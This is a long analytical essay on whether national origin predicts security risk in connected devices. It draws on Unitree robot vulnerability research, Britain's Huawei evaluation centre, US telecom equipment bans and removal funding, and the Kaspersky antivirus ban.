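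The flaw behind the September 2025 takeover exploit, which the agencies also cited, looks like carelessness. Makris and Finisterre had found it in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a robot on their Wi-Fi, and it affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that all the robots used the same built-in keys and did not properly check what they received.

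A maker that wanted secret control of its robots would have no use for this flaw, because it can already reach them through software updates. The flaw lets in any stranger who is close enough to the robot, but it doesn't help an agent in another country. Makris asked whether Unitree was introducing such flaws on purpose or through sloppy development, and called both answers "equally bad". That may be true for an owner deciding whether to unplug the robot, but the difference matters a great deal for judging whether Chinese origin predicts hostile intent.

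Unitree handled the report poorly. The researchers first contacted the company in May and, according to IEEE Spectrum, it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers went public, Unitree announced that it had "completed the majority of the fixes". If the company obeyed the 2021 reporting rules, a Chinese ministry knew of the flaw about four months before the robots' owners did.

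The data that the G1 humanoid sends out is a separate problem because it involves no break-in. *Cybersecurity AI: Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors*, a short paper by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, adds detail to the G1 study. In a ten-minute capture, the robot sent messages to servers in China every five minutes, with battery readings, joint positions and temperatures, and a list of active functions. The researchers found channels inside the robot that could carry sound, video and maps of its surroundings, but could not confirm that it sent any of these out.

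The longer study by Mayoral-Vilches gives two inconsistent figures for this traffic. It reports a rate of about 1 megabit per second to the main server, which would be enough for video, but also a total of 187,378 bytes over the ten minutes, or about 2.5 kilobits per second, some 400 times less. If the total is right, these messages could not have included live video, though a separate connection for the robot's voice assistant could still have carried transcripts of conversations.

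Unitree clearly intended the robot to send this data, since the reporting interval is one of its settings. The content fits remote maintenance, where joint temperatures can help show when a knee motor is about to fail. Part of the difficulty of switching the messages off, which the study treats as a sign of bad faith, comes from software that restarts any program that stops. Such software is ordinary in a machine that has to stay upright. Unitree should have asked for consent. Nothing in the captured data shows hostile intent, although the data is now stored where Chinese agencies can ask for it.

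Several later findings point to weak engineering:

- Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented flaws in Unitree's Bluetooth, radio and cloud connections at the 2025 congress of the CCC, a German hackers' association. They also exploited the AI agent in the robots.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes weak protection of the software updates for all of Unitree's current models. Nobody had publicly documented a way to install a doctored update when the notice came out.
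- NIST's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), in the US government's catalogue of flaws, describes a Go2 feature that accepted commands from anyone on the same network.
- Olivier Laflamme found a way to take over a nearby G1 without touching it, as told by Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*. Part of the problem was that Unitree's cloud service did not check whether a user owned the robot in question.

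Laflamme's case shows that a company's conduct can change while its country of origin stays the same. Unitree fixed the cloud flaw within about two months and paid a $5,000 reward, and Laflamme called its cooperation close to ideal. The flaws in the robot itself were harder to fix. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) reported that nobody had publicly verified a repaired version of its software when the findings came out on 27 August.

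### Flaws in robots from other countries

Testers have not examined other makers' robots as closely as Unitree's, so the long list of Unitree flaws does not show that Chinese robots are worse. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and available. Makris and Finisterre had earlier done the same kind of work on DJI's drones. A humanoid that costs as much as a house, or that its maker leases only to selected factories, will have few known flaws whatever its quality.

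Researchers have found similar problems when they have looked at other makers. Mayoral-Vilches recounts that in 2017 Davide Quarta and colleagues found backdoors in the firmware of an industrial robot controller from ABB, a Swiss-Swedish company, and ways around its login. By 2020 researchers had catalogued more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in robots, and makers were taking several years on average to fix them. The US Federal Trade Commission said that in 2021 an intruder accessed about 150,000 live feeds from connected cameras made by Verkada, a Californian company.

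No published study appears to compare robots from different countries on the same tests. The closest is a table in *Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* that compares the G1, a Chinese robot, with the "industry average". The paper rates the G1's defences as the most mature its authors have seen in a commercial robot. The comparison deserves little weight, because the table does not break down the industry by country and lists the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, although the same paper describes secret keys built into every unit.

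A useful study would run identical tests on similar robots from several countries and hide the brand from whoever grades the results. It could establish whether undisclosed connections are more common in Chinese products. It would provide less evidence about intent, and it could not measure the chance of a future government order, which is the main subject of the legal argument.

### What origin adds to the odds

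Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a suspect origin should matter. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of devices hide some means of hostile access, and that the suspect origin is 8 times as common among those devices as among the rest. Suppose also that a laboratory test catches half of the devices with hostile access and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

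Among 100,000 devices, 1,000 hide hostile access. If 80% of these and 10% of the clean devices come from the suspect country, the numbers look like this:

| Group | Hide hostile access | Clean | Chance of hostile access |
|---|---|---|---|
| All devices | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Suspect origin | 800 | 9,900 | 7.5% |
| Suspect origin, passed the test | 400 | 9,405 | 4.1% |
| Suspect origin, failed the test | 400 | 495 | 45% |
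| Other origins, untested | 200 | 89,100 | 0.2% |

If origin is this informative, ignoring it would be foolish. A suspect device that has passed the test is still about 18 times as likely to hide something as an untested device from elsewhere. The test would have to catch about 88% of bad devices for a pass to lower a suspect device's risk to the 1% average. A laboratory may fall well short of that if it can't find functions that stay dormant until they receive a command.

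But even here, more than nine in ten suspect devices are clean, and a ban would exclude about 12 clean devices for each bad one. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the suspect origin is 8 times as common among bad devices as among clean ones, a ratio nobody has measured for robots. If it were only twice as common, a suspect device would have about a 2% chance of being bad. If it were equally common in both groups, knowing the origin would not help the buyer identify bad devices.

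The Unitree findings do little to establish that number. A finding is evidence of hostile intent only if it is more likely to turn up in a hostile maker's products than in a careless maker's. The Bluetooth flaw is barely more likely to come from a hostile maker, and the undisclosed service on the Go1 is somewhat stronger evidence. Most of the case for a number well above 1 has to come from Chinese law and from what is known about Chinese intelligence agencies.

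### One order can reach a whole fleet

Devices from one maker are not compromised independently, so a 7.5% chance per device doesn't show how many could be compromised at once. Suppose the warehouse has 100 robots. If each has a separate 7.5% chance of hostile access, the manager should expect seven or eight compromised robots and can plan to lose a few. If all 100 come from one maker, and the danger is an order to that maker, there is a 92.5% chance that none will be compromised and a 7.5% chance that all of them will be at once. The average number of compromised robots is the same in both cases, but only the second could shut down the warehouse.

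The harm also grows faster than the number of devices. The Hudson Institute report, for example, cites a Reuters report that someone could switch off Chinese-made inverters remotely and cause widespread blackouts. An electricity grid can easily cope with one inverter failing, but it may not cope if a large share of them fail in the same second. Humanoid robots could pose a similar problem if one country goes on making most of them.

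The risk also adds up over time. If there were a 1% chance each year that a government gave a maker such an order and the maker obeyed, the chance of this happening at least once in a robot's eight-year life would be nearly 8%. The 1% figure is also invented.

Buying from several makers reduces the risk of government interference only if no single government can give orders to all of them. Five Chinese suppliers would protect the warehouse against one company's bankruptcy, but not against an order from Beijing to all five. Suppliers in five countries would limit what any one government could do. This is a better argument for considering origin than anything in the Unitree findings, and it would hold even if Chinese robots were individually as secure as all others.

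It does not clearly favour a ban on all foreign robots, though. If the ban leaves American buyers with only two or three domestic makers, more of their robots will depend on the same update servers, which an attacker could exploit without a government order. Unitree's shared Bluetooth keys were a mistake that put whole product lines at risk, and a domestic maker could make it too. It is less clear how far an attack would spread from robot to robot, since Laflamme tested this on only two machines in one room.

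### Whether to wait for proof

Supporters of early action argue that proof would come too late. An order to a Chinese robot maker to carry out sabotage would be secret, so the first public evidence might be the sabotage itself. By then Chinese robots could be in thousands of factories. The Hudson Institute report argues that American policymakers recognized the danger from Huawei only after the company dominated the telecom equipment market. It recommends banning the purchase and deployment of Chinese robots now, along with Chinese parts and the American subsidiaries of Chinese robotics companies.

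Robbins repeated the argument at a House hearing in July 2026 on the GUARD Act, a bill to keep Chinese-made humanoids and robot dogs out of critical infrastructure. IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The longer we wait, the more the installed base grows." Brett Guthrie, who chairs the full committee, pointed to Congress's earlier action on Chinese telecom equipment and drones.

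This is a reasonable argument for precaution. People insure their houses without proof that there will be a fire, and replacing robots later may cost far more than never buying them. But the argument rests on the size of the possible harm, so even a 1% risk might justify a ban if the harm were large. It does not show that the risk is high or how wide the ban should be.

Some of the testimony went beyond the evidence. Robbins told the July hearing that connected robots were collecting audio and were "known to be directing data directly back to the PRC". The G1 study supports the second claim for data about the robot's own state, but it did not confirm that the robot transmitted audio.

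Part of the case that origin is a poor proxy for harmful behaviour comes from the people who found the flaws. Mayoral-Vilches accused Unitree of ignoring security reports "as other manufacturers do", and the same problems turn up in products from countries that nobody proposes to ban. Chinese state hackers have also broken into American networks without needing Chinese-made devices, in the Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon campaigns. At the July hearing Lindsay Gorman, a former White House technology adviser, warned that AI may give attackers the advantage. If so, Chinese hackers would find it easier to use an insecure robot from any country.

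The two sides are partly talking about different harms. For data theft through a badly protected camera, the maker's skill probably matters more than its country, and a buyer can partly assess that skill through tests. Origin is more useful for predicting sabotage ordered by a government, because that depends on who can command the maker.

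## Telecom equipment: testing Huawei and excluding it

Britain tested Huawei's telecom equipment for about ten years before ordering phone companies to remove it from their 5G networks. The United States relied on exclusion and paid small carriers to remove the Huawei equipment they already had. Although a mobile base station doesn't move, it raises much the same problem as a robot, because the supplier can change the software after sale and a foreign government may be able to give the supplier orders.

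### A testing centre that Huawei owned

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei's British subsidiary owned it, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had the final say over which products the centre examined. The centre's permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

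An Oversight Board supervised the centre from 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecom industry. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

Huawei gave the centre the source code for its software. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

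When the centre found a flaw, it normally told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If the flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the details while British networks protected themselves, as it did in 2019. This exception looks even more sensible now that Chinese rules require companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days.

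A testing centre that belongs to the company it tests has a conflict of interest, but the safeguards seem to have worked, because the centre's findings about Huawei were damning. The problems that arose were fairly mundane. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that in 2020 Huawei was late in fulfilling six of nine hardware requests, which did not harm the centre's work. The board was more concerned about a contractual matter that had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to test.

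### What the centre found in Huawei's code

In 2017 the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that the centre's work sufficiently mitigated the risks from Huawei's equipment. It lowered its assessment in 2018, and in 2019 it said it could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. The previous year, the centre had told phone companies about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, including default passwords and other basic mistakes.

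The software for Huawei's 4G base stations shows how bad the engineering was. It relied on OpenSSL, a free program that many products use to encrypt network traffic. OpenSSL's developers regularly fix flaws in it, so a manufacturer should keep one up-to-date copy. One version of Huawei's software contained 70 complete copies of four different OpenSSL releases, plus 304 partial copies. A later version had only 6 complete and 17 partial copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

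Huawei internally banned certain unsafe data-copying functions, which attackers can exploit to take over a machine. The centre found that about 11% of the relevant calls in one part of the base station still used them. In places, Huawei's programmers had also redefined a function with "safe" in its name so that it ran the unsafe version. A reviewer who searched the code for the banned name would have missed these. The board suspected that some developers were trying to hide bad practice instead of fixing it.

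The NCSC did not believe the Chinese state had caused these defects. This judgement carries some weight because the NCSC is part of an intelligence agency and its testers had seen the source code. But it covers only the defects the centre found, and it cannot rule out a later order from the Chinese government.

Corrigan (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, mentions a 2019 accusation that China used Huawei equipment to spy on the headquarters of the African Union. An FBI investigation also found that Huawei equipment near American military bases could capture and disrupt restricted communications, but the investigators disclosed no evidence that it had done so.

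### Whether the reviewed code was the code in use

Phone companies run binaries, the machine-readable files that Huawei builds from source code. If Huawei built them from different source code from the code the centre reviewed, the centre would learn little from its review about the equipment in British networks.

The centre tried to settle this by building the software from the source code and comparing the result with Huawei's binary. It had to be able to explain any differences. By the end of 2018 it had not finished checking any of the latest batch of products. It had succeeded earlier with one broadband product, but no British phone company could use that version.

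Huawei's disorderly build process made the comparison difficult. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some tools could produce different output from the same source code. So, eight years after the centre opened, its staff still could not be confident that the code they had read was the code running in Britain.

The next year went better. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) reported that the centre had matched eight builds to their source code. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei treated each match as a special project when it should have been a routine result of building software properly. Even a perfect match would only have shown that the centre had reviewed the right code, which could still have flaws.

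In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station. This multiplied the centre's work, because it could not test one version and apply the result to the others. Robot testers would face the same problem if a manufacturer shipped different software to each large customer.

Testing led Huawei to make repairs. In 2020 it fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported, and it worked with phone companies to replace or update many of the circuit boards that ran an outdated operating system. But the oversight board still saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering that year. In one earlier case, Huawei introduced another major problem while fixing critical flaws in its broadband equipment.

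The NCSC argued that finding so many problems showed the arrangement was working. This is partly right, because phone companies could protect their networks against flaws they knew about. The NCSC said it could offer even limited assurance only because the centre had made the defects fairly well understood. This helped phone companies manage equipment already in place, but it gave nobody a reason to trust Huawei's next product. The centre examined only Huawei, so its reports can't show whether Ericsson's or Nokia's code was any better.

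### Why Britain banned Huawei from 5G

In January 2020, despite these findings, the British government still planned to let Huawei supply part of the 5G network. The NCSC (2020) classed Huawei as a "high risk vendor", partly because of its poor engineering and partly because China's intelligence law could force it to harm Britain. It advised keeping such vendors out of the core of the network, which controls the rest, and capping their share of base stations and other equipment at 35%. According to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020), the government's experts were satisfied that these limits made the risk manageable.

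In May 2019 the United States restricted sales of American technology to Huawei, but Huawei had stockpiled parts and could design its own chips to replace American ones. In May 2020 the United States extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made from Huawei's designs using American technology. The NCSC concluded that no supplier could legally make Huawei's own chips for it, because American technology was so common in chipmaking.

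The NCSC considered two main ways for Huawei to continue. Huawei could redesign its products around chips from other companies, but the NCSC had no confidence that it could do this safely, given its engineering record. Or it could help build a chip industry that needed no American technology, which would normally take decades. In that case, the testing centre would have had to examine the new tools as well as the products, and the NCSC thought it might never gain confidence in either.

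The sanctions also affected the testing centre directly, because it was part of Huawei's British subsidiary. Huawei might no longer have been allowed to send it new products or code. In November 2020 the centre moved to a separate company that was not under sanctions.

On 14 July 2020, ministers banned the purchase of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and required all Huawei equipment to be removed from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The sanctions determined the timing. The government announced no new test finding, and the Oversight Board had no input into the decision. The test results influenced the decision indirectly, by giving the NCSC reason to doubt that Huawei could redesign its products safely.

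Some people suspected a political motive. Bloomberg's *U.K. Told Huawei That U.S. Pressure Contributed to Ban* relays a newspaper report that British officials had privately told Huawei that American pressure played a part. Donald Trump claimed to have intervened personally, while the British government insisted that its decision was technical. Both accounts could be true, since the American sanctions were a form of pressure and also changed the technical facts. Nothing suggests that Britain had learned anything new about China. RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from a British defence think tank, points out that the cyber threat from China was already well understood.

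Washington caused the supply interruption in this case, although buyers of Chinese equipment worry that Beijing might cause one. Huawei's origin mattered to British phone companies partly because it made Huawei a target for American sanctions, which no one could have predicted by inspecting its code. The sanctions also made British testing much harder.

### The cost of removing Huawei in Britain

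The NCSC called rapidly replacing much of the national network "perilous" and warned that the work would leave phone companies almost no capacity to defend against other cyber threats, which it considered more significant. Excluding Huawei also reduced competition. It left Britain's mobile networks with two major suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia. Fibre broadband had only two before the ban, Huawei and Nokia, so the NCSC allowed a transition period to avoid dependence on one company.

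The ban became legally binding in October 2022, when the UK government sent orders to 35 telecom operators, according to its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). The operators had until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei equipment from the core of their networks. BT missed that deadline, according to ITPro's *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline*. City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m* quotes a Vodafone executive who said the extra expense had forced Vodafone to scale back 5G.

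Replacing Huawei equipment was still taking longer than expected in January 2026, according to *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell whether every operator is on schedule. Ofcom, the telecom regulator, reports to the government on the operators' progress but does not hold a list of breaches, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026).

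### Paying American carriers to replace Huawei and ZTE

The American approach began with Section 889 of a 2018 defence law, which barred federal agencies from buying equipment made by Huawei, its Chinese competitor ZTE, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, and the radio maker Hytera. It also barred agencies from working with contractors that used the equipment.

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, which also provided for the Covered List, set up a programme known as "rip and replace" to pay small carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment already in use. Many of these carriers served rural areas and could not afford to replace the equipment themselves.

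Congress initially provided $1.9 billion, about $3.1 billion less than the carriers needed. Corrigan was still urging Congress to fill the gap in February 2024. The FCC borrowed the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury in March 2025. It repaid the loan early from a June 2026 auction of radio frequencies, which raised $3.57 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026). The total of nearly $5 billion averages about $40 million for each of the programme's 126 projects.

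Carriers finished projects faster after the money arrived. They had completed 13 by the FCC's December 2025 report to Congress and 53 by its June 2026 report, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). That left 58% unfinished more than six years after Congress passed the law, and the FCC gave most of the remaining carriers more time.

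Completion also depends on what carriers report. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* describes a provider that agreed to pay $11,000 after it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its foreign equipment. The programme can't protect anyone from equipment that reappears in another network, though one small case doesn't show that unconfirmed destruction is common.

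Other Huawei equipment stayed on the market for years. The FCC stopped authorizing new models in November 2022, but importers could still bring in models it had already approved. On 26 June 2026 it banned those imports too for equipment from companies listed in 2024 or earlier, according to FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026). Companies already using the equipment could keep it.

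Corrigan told the commission that a Georgetown University study found at least 1,681 state and local government bodies had bought equipment from the five companies between 2015 and 2021. Purchases fell after the federal bans took effect but did not stop.

The figure includes purchases from before the 2018 law, and it counts buyers, so a town with one camera counts as much as a state with thousands. Most of the purchases were legal because the federal rules did not bind state and local governments. But Corrigan calls the count a low-end estimate, and buyers may not recognize restricted cameras sold under another company's brand.

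These findings weaken the third premise of the case for bans, that a ban removes the excluded devices. Price explains much of the continued buying. Corrigan's example is a rural school district that may have to choose between a Hikvision or Dahua playground camera and no camera. A ban on warehouse robots would put small companies in a similar position if domestic models cost far more.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

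Even removing all Huawei equipment would not show that the remaining equipment deserved trust. Two Chinese hacking campaigns, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, got into American networks through equipment from American companies. *The FCC Got the Router Ban Wrong. It Knew Better* (Wallsten, 2026) summarizes what government agencies and Cisco's researchers reported about the campaigns.

According to the Department of Justice, Volt Typhoon mainly hijacked Cisco and Netgear routers and used them to conceal attacks on critical infrastructure. The routers were easy targets because the companies no longer issued security updates for these older models. The FBI urged owners to replace them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA advised manufacturers to design products more securely and update them automatically.

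Salt Typhoon got into major American telecom carriers through Cisco equipment. Cisco's researchers reported that in most of the intrusions they reviewed, the hackers had used stolen login details. Cisco has an interest in blaming passwords for break-ins through its own products, so this account deserves some caution. But if it is right, no rule about where Cisco built the equipment would have kept the hackers out.

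These cases don't show that American equipment is worse than Chinese equipment, because hackers attack whatever their targets use and American networks contain a lot of Cisco products. Wallsten doesn't say how much Chinese equipment the victims had, which would help show whether its absence made any difference. But the removal programme was for small carriers, while Salt Typhoon entered major ones, so finishing every removal project on time would probably not have stopped it.

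Supporters of bans can reply that excluding Huawei was never meant to stop intrusions like Salt Typhoon, so the intrusion doesn't show that the ban failed. A supplier has permanent access through its updates, whereas an intruder with a stolen password has to find a way in and can be locked out again. A ban removes the supplier's access, and other measures have to deal with stolen passwords and old routers.

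The reply works well for Huawei but badly for the router ban of March 2026. The FCC cited Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon to justify that ban, so it is fair to ask whether the ban would have stopped them. Netgear makes its routers abroad, so they would count as foreign-produced under the new rule, but that is not why the hackers could get in. The same model built in Texas would have been just as exposed once Netgear stopped updating it.

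The router ban could even add to the number of outdated devices. When Wallsten wrote, the FCC had promised to allow security updates for existing foreign routers until at least March 2027. If that permission expired, millions of routers could be left without security updates, like those Volt Typhoon exploited.

Britain combined its Huawei ban with rules for every phone company, whoever supplies its equipment. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 allows the regulator to inspect companies and fine them up to 10% of turnover for breaking their security duties. Those rules could give customers some reason to trust networks built with Ericsson and Nokia equipment, whereas the Huawei ban provides no evidence of how well those two companies write code.

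### Four years for Huawei, three days for routers

Wallsten objects mainly to the procedure. Congress named Huawei and ZTE in 2018, and the FCC designated them as threats in 2020 and placed them on the Covered List in 2021. The FCC then asked for public comments on how to restrict new equipment and adopted the rules unanimously in November 2022. For routers, officials convened by the White House made a finding, and the FCC acted on it three days later without asking for comments. The robot listing took one day.

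| | Huawei and ZTE | Routers | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the rule targets | Two named companies | All foreign production | All foreign production |
| Time to a ban on new models | About four years from the 2018 law | Three days from the finding | One day from the finding |
| Public comments first | Yes | No | No |
| Equipment already installed | Government pays small carriers to remove it | Owners may keep it | Owners may keep it |

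The slower process made the rules more precise. Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera convinced the FCC that they posed different risks from Huawei and ZTE, so it froze their applications until they had documented safeguards. Comments also led it to exempt simple radios with connections slower than 200 kilobits per second, the same threshold the robot listing uses.

The process also gave the FCC answers to legal objections, including the claim that the rules unfairly punished particular companies. A federal court upheld the related restrictions in the 2018 law. The December 2025 listing of foreign drones, which was as broad as the router ban, already faces a court challenge.

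The comparison falls well short of what Wallsten calls "a controlled experiment", because the products and circumstances differed and the results Wallsten compares are features of the rules. Nobody has measured whether the Huawei rules made networks safer than a quick ban would have. Wallsten concedes that the FCC may have had little choice about listing the routers, but argues that it could have consulted the public on how to apply the ban.

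The slow process also let importers bring in older Huawei models until June 2026, almost eight years after Congress named the company. Supporters of early action on humanoid robots want to avoid this kind of delay. Wallsten responds to calls for speed by arguing that the router ban was hardly an emergency measure, since it left millions of foreign routers in place. This argument is good for routers but weaker for humanoids, which, unlike routers, are not already in most homes.

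Congress may change the procedure. In September 2026 Representatives Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone introduced a bill to increase oversight of the Covered List (Neenan, 2026, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*). The freeze on Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera showed that acting quickly need not rule out careful reasoning, because the FCC could stop new applications at once and then take a year or two to decide which companies had earned an exception.

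## Antivirus software: what the Kaspersky ban removed

Buying antivirus software takes much the same kind of trust as buying a warehouse robot. The program can read nearly everything on a computer, sends information back to its maker, and changes constantly because new viruses keep appearing. In June 2024 the United States banned the antivirus programs of Kaspersky, a company headquartered in Moscow. Kaspersky had offered to let outsiders check its software, but the government refused and explained why.

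The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which restricts technology trade on security grounds, explained the ban in its *Final Determination* (2024). Kaspersky's software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so it can access everything on the device. It can also send suspicious files and details about the computer to a cloud service, the Kaspersky Security Network. According to the bureau, the data this service could collect includes the computer's location, its account names, the programs running on it and certain websites its owner visits. Kaspersky decides what counts as suspicious and can change the criteria daily.

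An inspection of antivirus software therefore goes out of date even faster than one of a robot. The maker can also do harm by not updating the program, because a program that doesn't recognize the latest viruses gives little protection against them, while a robot that misses an update can usually still carry shelves.

### From federal offices to the whole country

In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal agencies to find Kaspersky products on their systems within 30 days, plan their removal within 60 and start removing them after 90 (CISA, *BOD 17-01*). The law allows such orders against a "known or reasonably suspected" threat (DHS, 2017), so the department did not have to prove that Kaspersky had done anything wrong. Congress then extended the prohibition to the whole federal government. Kaspersky challenged the restrictions in court and lost in May 2018.

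The nationwide ban took much longer. In August 2021, the Justice Department asked Commerce to investigate. Commerce demanded documents from Kaspersky in May 2022, met the company several times, sent it a preliminary decision in October 2023 and considered its written reply before deciding. Kaspersky had about two years to argue its case, whereas robot makers had no chance to comment before the FCC's listing.

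The bureau gave three reasons for the ban:

- Kaspersky is subject to Russian jurisdiction.
- Its software could expose Americans' data to the Russian government.
- Russia could use the software to install malware, or could have Kaspersky hold back virus updates.

The facts about jurisdiction were unusually clear. Eugene Kaspersky, the founder, chief executive and majority owner, is Russian and lives in Russia. A Russian company holds the rights to the software, and much of the development happens in Russia. Kaspersky did not dispute that it must comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. The bureau added that it was judging only whether someone could use the software "strategically to cause harm", not how well it caught viruses.

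From 20 July 2024 Kaspersky could not sign new American customers, and from 29 September it could not send updates to existing ones. Owners could legally keep the software, but the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that they would bear the risk. Stopping updates closed the channel for the feared harm, but it also left anyone who kept the program with worsening protection. By contrast, the FCC let updates continue for robots already on the market, so owners get security fixes and makers keep their access to the robots.

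### What the public knows about misuse

The best-known allegation came in October 2017, when the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers working for the Russian government had stolen secret files from a National Security Agency contractor's home computer. They had apparently found the files through the contractor's Kaspersky software. Kaspersky replied that its software had collected American hacking tools from such a computer in 2014 because it recognized them as malware, and that the company had deleted its copy.

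Both accounts could be true. Antivirus programs are supposed to collect suspicious files, and Russian intelligence could have obtained them without the company's knowledge. The 2017 order allowed for this possibility. SlashGear's *DHS Bans Kaspersky On Federal PCs Over Russia Fears* quotes the department's concern that Russia could exploit the software "whether acting on its own or in collaboration with Kaspersky". Data Center Knowledge's *US Bans All Kaspersky Lab Products From Federal Agencies* reports that the department also mentioned ties between certain Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence.

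The 2024 determination is mostly about what Russia "could" do. The bureau said its evidence came from Kaspersky documents, public sources and unclassified information from other agencies. Its published reasoning includes no case in which Kaspersky harmed a customer.

When it announced the ban, the Bureau of Industry and Security also put three Kaspersky companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. In its announcement, the bureau cited their "cooperation with Russian military and intelligence authorities". Unlike the ban, this was a serious accusation about the company's conduct, but the bureau does not seem to have published its evidence. Kaspersky (2024) denied being a threat and attributed the ban to geopolitics and "theoretical concerns".

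### What Kaspersky offered instead of a ban

Kaspersky had been trying to answer such suspicions for years. Through its Global Transparency Initiative, Kaspersky (2018) invited outsiders to review its source code, software updates and virus-detection rules. By the time of the ban, it was processing and storing threat data from North American users in Switzerland.

Kaspersky's *A shield of trust*, which appeared a month after the ban, describes a larger offer to the Commerce Department:

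- American customers' data would stay in the United States or a close ally, with controls to keep out employees elsewhere. Local staff would analyse threats and write some of the virus signatures, the descriptions that let the program recognize malware.
- An outside reviewer would check that the data Kaspersky collected contained nothing personal and served only to detect threats.
- A reviewer reporting to the regulator would examine code and updates. In the strictest version, the reviewer could block any update before it reached customers and would sign each approved one, so that nobody could alter it afterwards.
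- The reviewer would also get the full history of the source code and a copy of the system that turns it into a finished program, in order to build the software independently and compare the results.

Huawei's British testers struggled for years to show that the code they had read was the code in use, and the independent builds would have addressed that problem. The blocking review went further than anything in the British arrangement, because it would have put an outsider between the maker and the customer every time the software changed.

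### Why Commerce refused

The bureau took up Kaspersky's proposals under each of its three reasons for the ban.

Kaspersky proposed two changes to its American operations and staffing to address the jurisdiction concern. The bureau answered that these did not separate the American business from the foreign one. Employees abroad, including in Russia, could still get into the technical systems, so the Russian government could still force Kaspersky to give it access to American customers' computers.

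Kaspersky argued that its staff in Russia could see only data that was aggregated or did not identify anyone. The bureau replied that this depended on internal policies, which managers could change at will and engineers could bypass by designing vulnerabilities into the code. The software's licence terms also allowed it to collect device identifiers, registration details and locations, which together could identify a person. The bureau found none of the proposed measures "completely effective". In particular, they did not adequately address flaws that might enter the software during its design, which took place mostly outside the United States.

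The bureau argued that safeguards against malicious code would not fully prevent sabotage, because Kaspersky could instead tell Russian hackers which computers ran which vulnerable programs. The proposals also did not address the possibility that Kaspersky would withhold virus signatures or misuse its kernel access in other ways.

The point about withheld signatures is the hardest to answer, because a reviewer can block a bad update but can't release a good one that the maker never submits. Local staff writing their own signatures would have helped only against threats they found themselves. The bureau's point about data is weaker as stated, since no supplier of any nationality could show that its safeguards were "completely effective".

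Outsiders can't fully judge whether Kaspersky got a fair hearing. The company says its proposal was "simply ignored". The bureau says it considered the measures individually and together, but its detailed answers are in an appendix kept confidential because it contains Kaspersky's business information. In the public part of its determination, the bureau never mentions the strongest part of the offer, a reviewer with the power to block updates. It also says that foreign employees would keep their access, whereas Kaspersky says it offered controls to keep them out of the systems that process American data.

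If jurisdiction was the deciding reason, the quality of the audits made no difference, because an audit cannot change where a company is based. To address that concern, Kaspersky would have had to separate its American business from Moscow, perhaps by selling it.

A Chinese robot maker could make the same offer, and two of the objections would be weaker. Robots need updates less often than antivirus programs, so a reviewer would have time to examine each update, and the maker could do less damage by withholding one. The objection about jurisdiction would be just as strong.

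### Kaspersky code in other companies' products

Kaspersky also licensed its virus scanner to other companies. ZoneAlarm, a security program from the Israeli company Check Point, used it for years. The 2017 order explicitly exempted Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, so an agency could remove Kaspersky's own program and keep the same scanner under another name.

The 2024 ban dealt with this by prohibiting anyone from building Kaspersky's software into other products or services for the American market. It applies to software that Kaspersky designed or supplied even "in part", with no threshold like the robot listing's 65%. The bureau considered these hidden copies an added risk because users were less likely to know where the code came from and might bring it into sensitive networks by accident.

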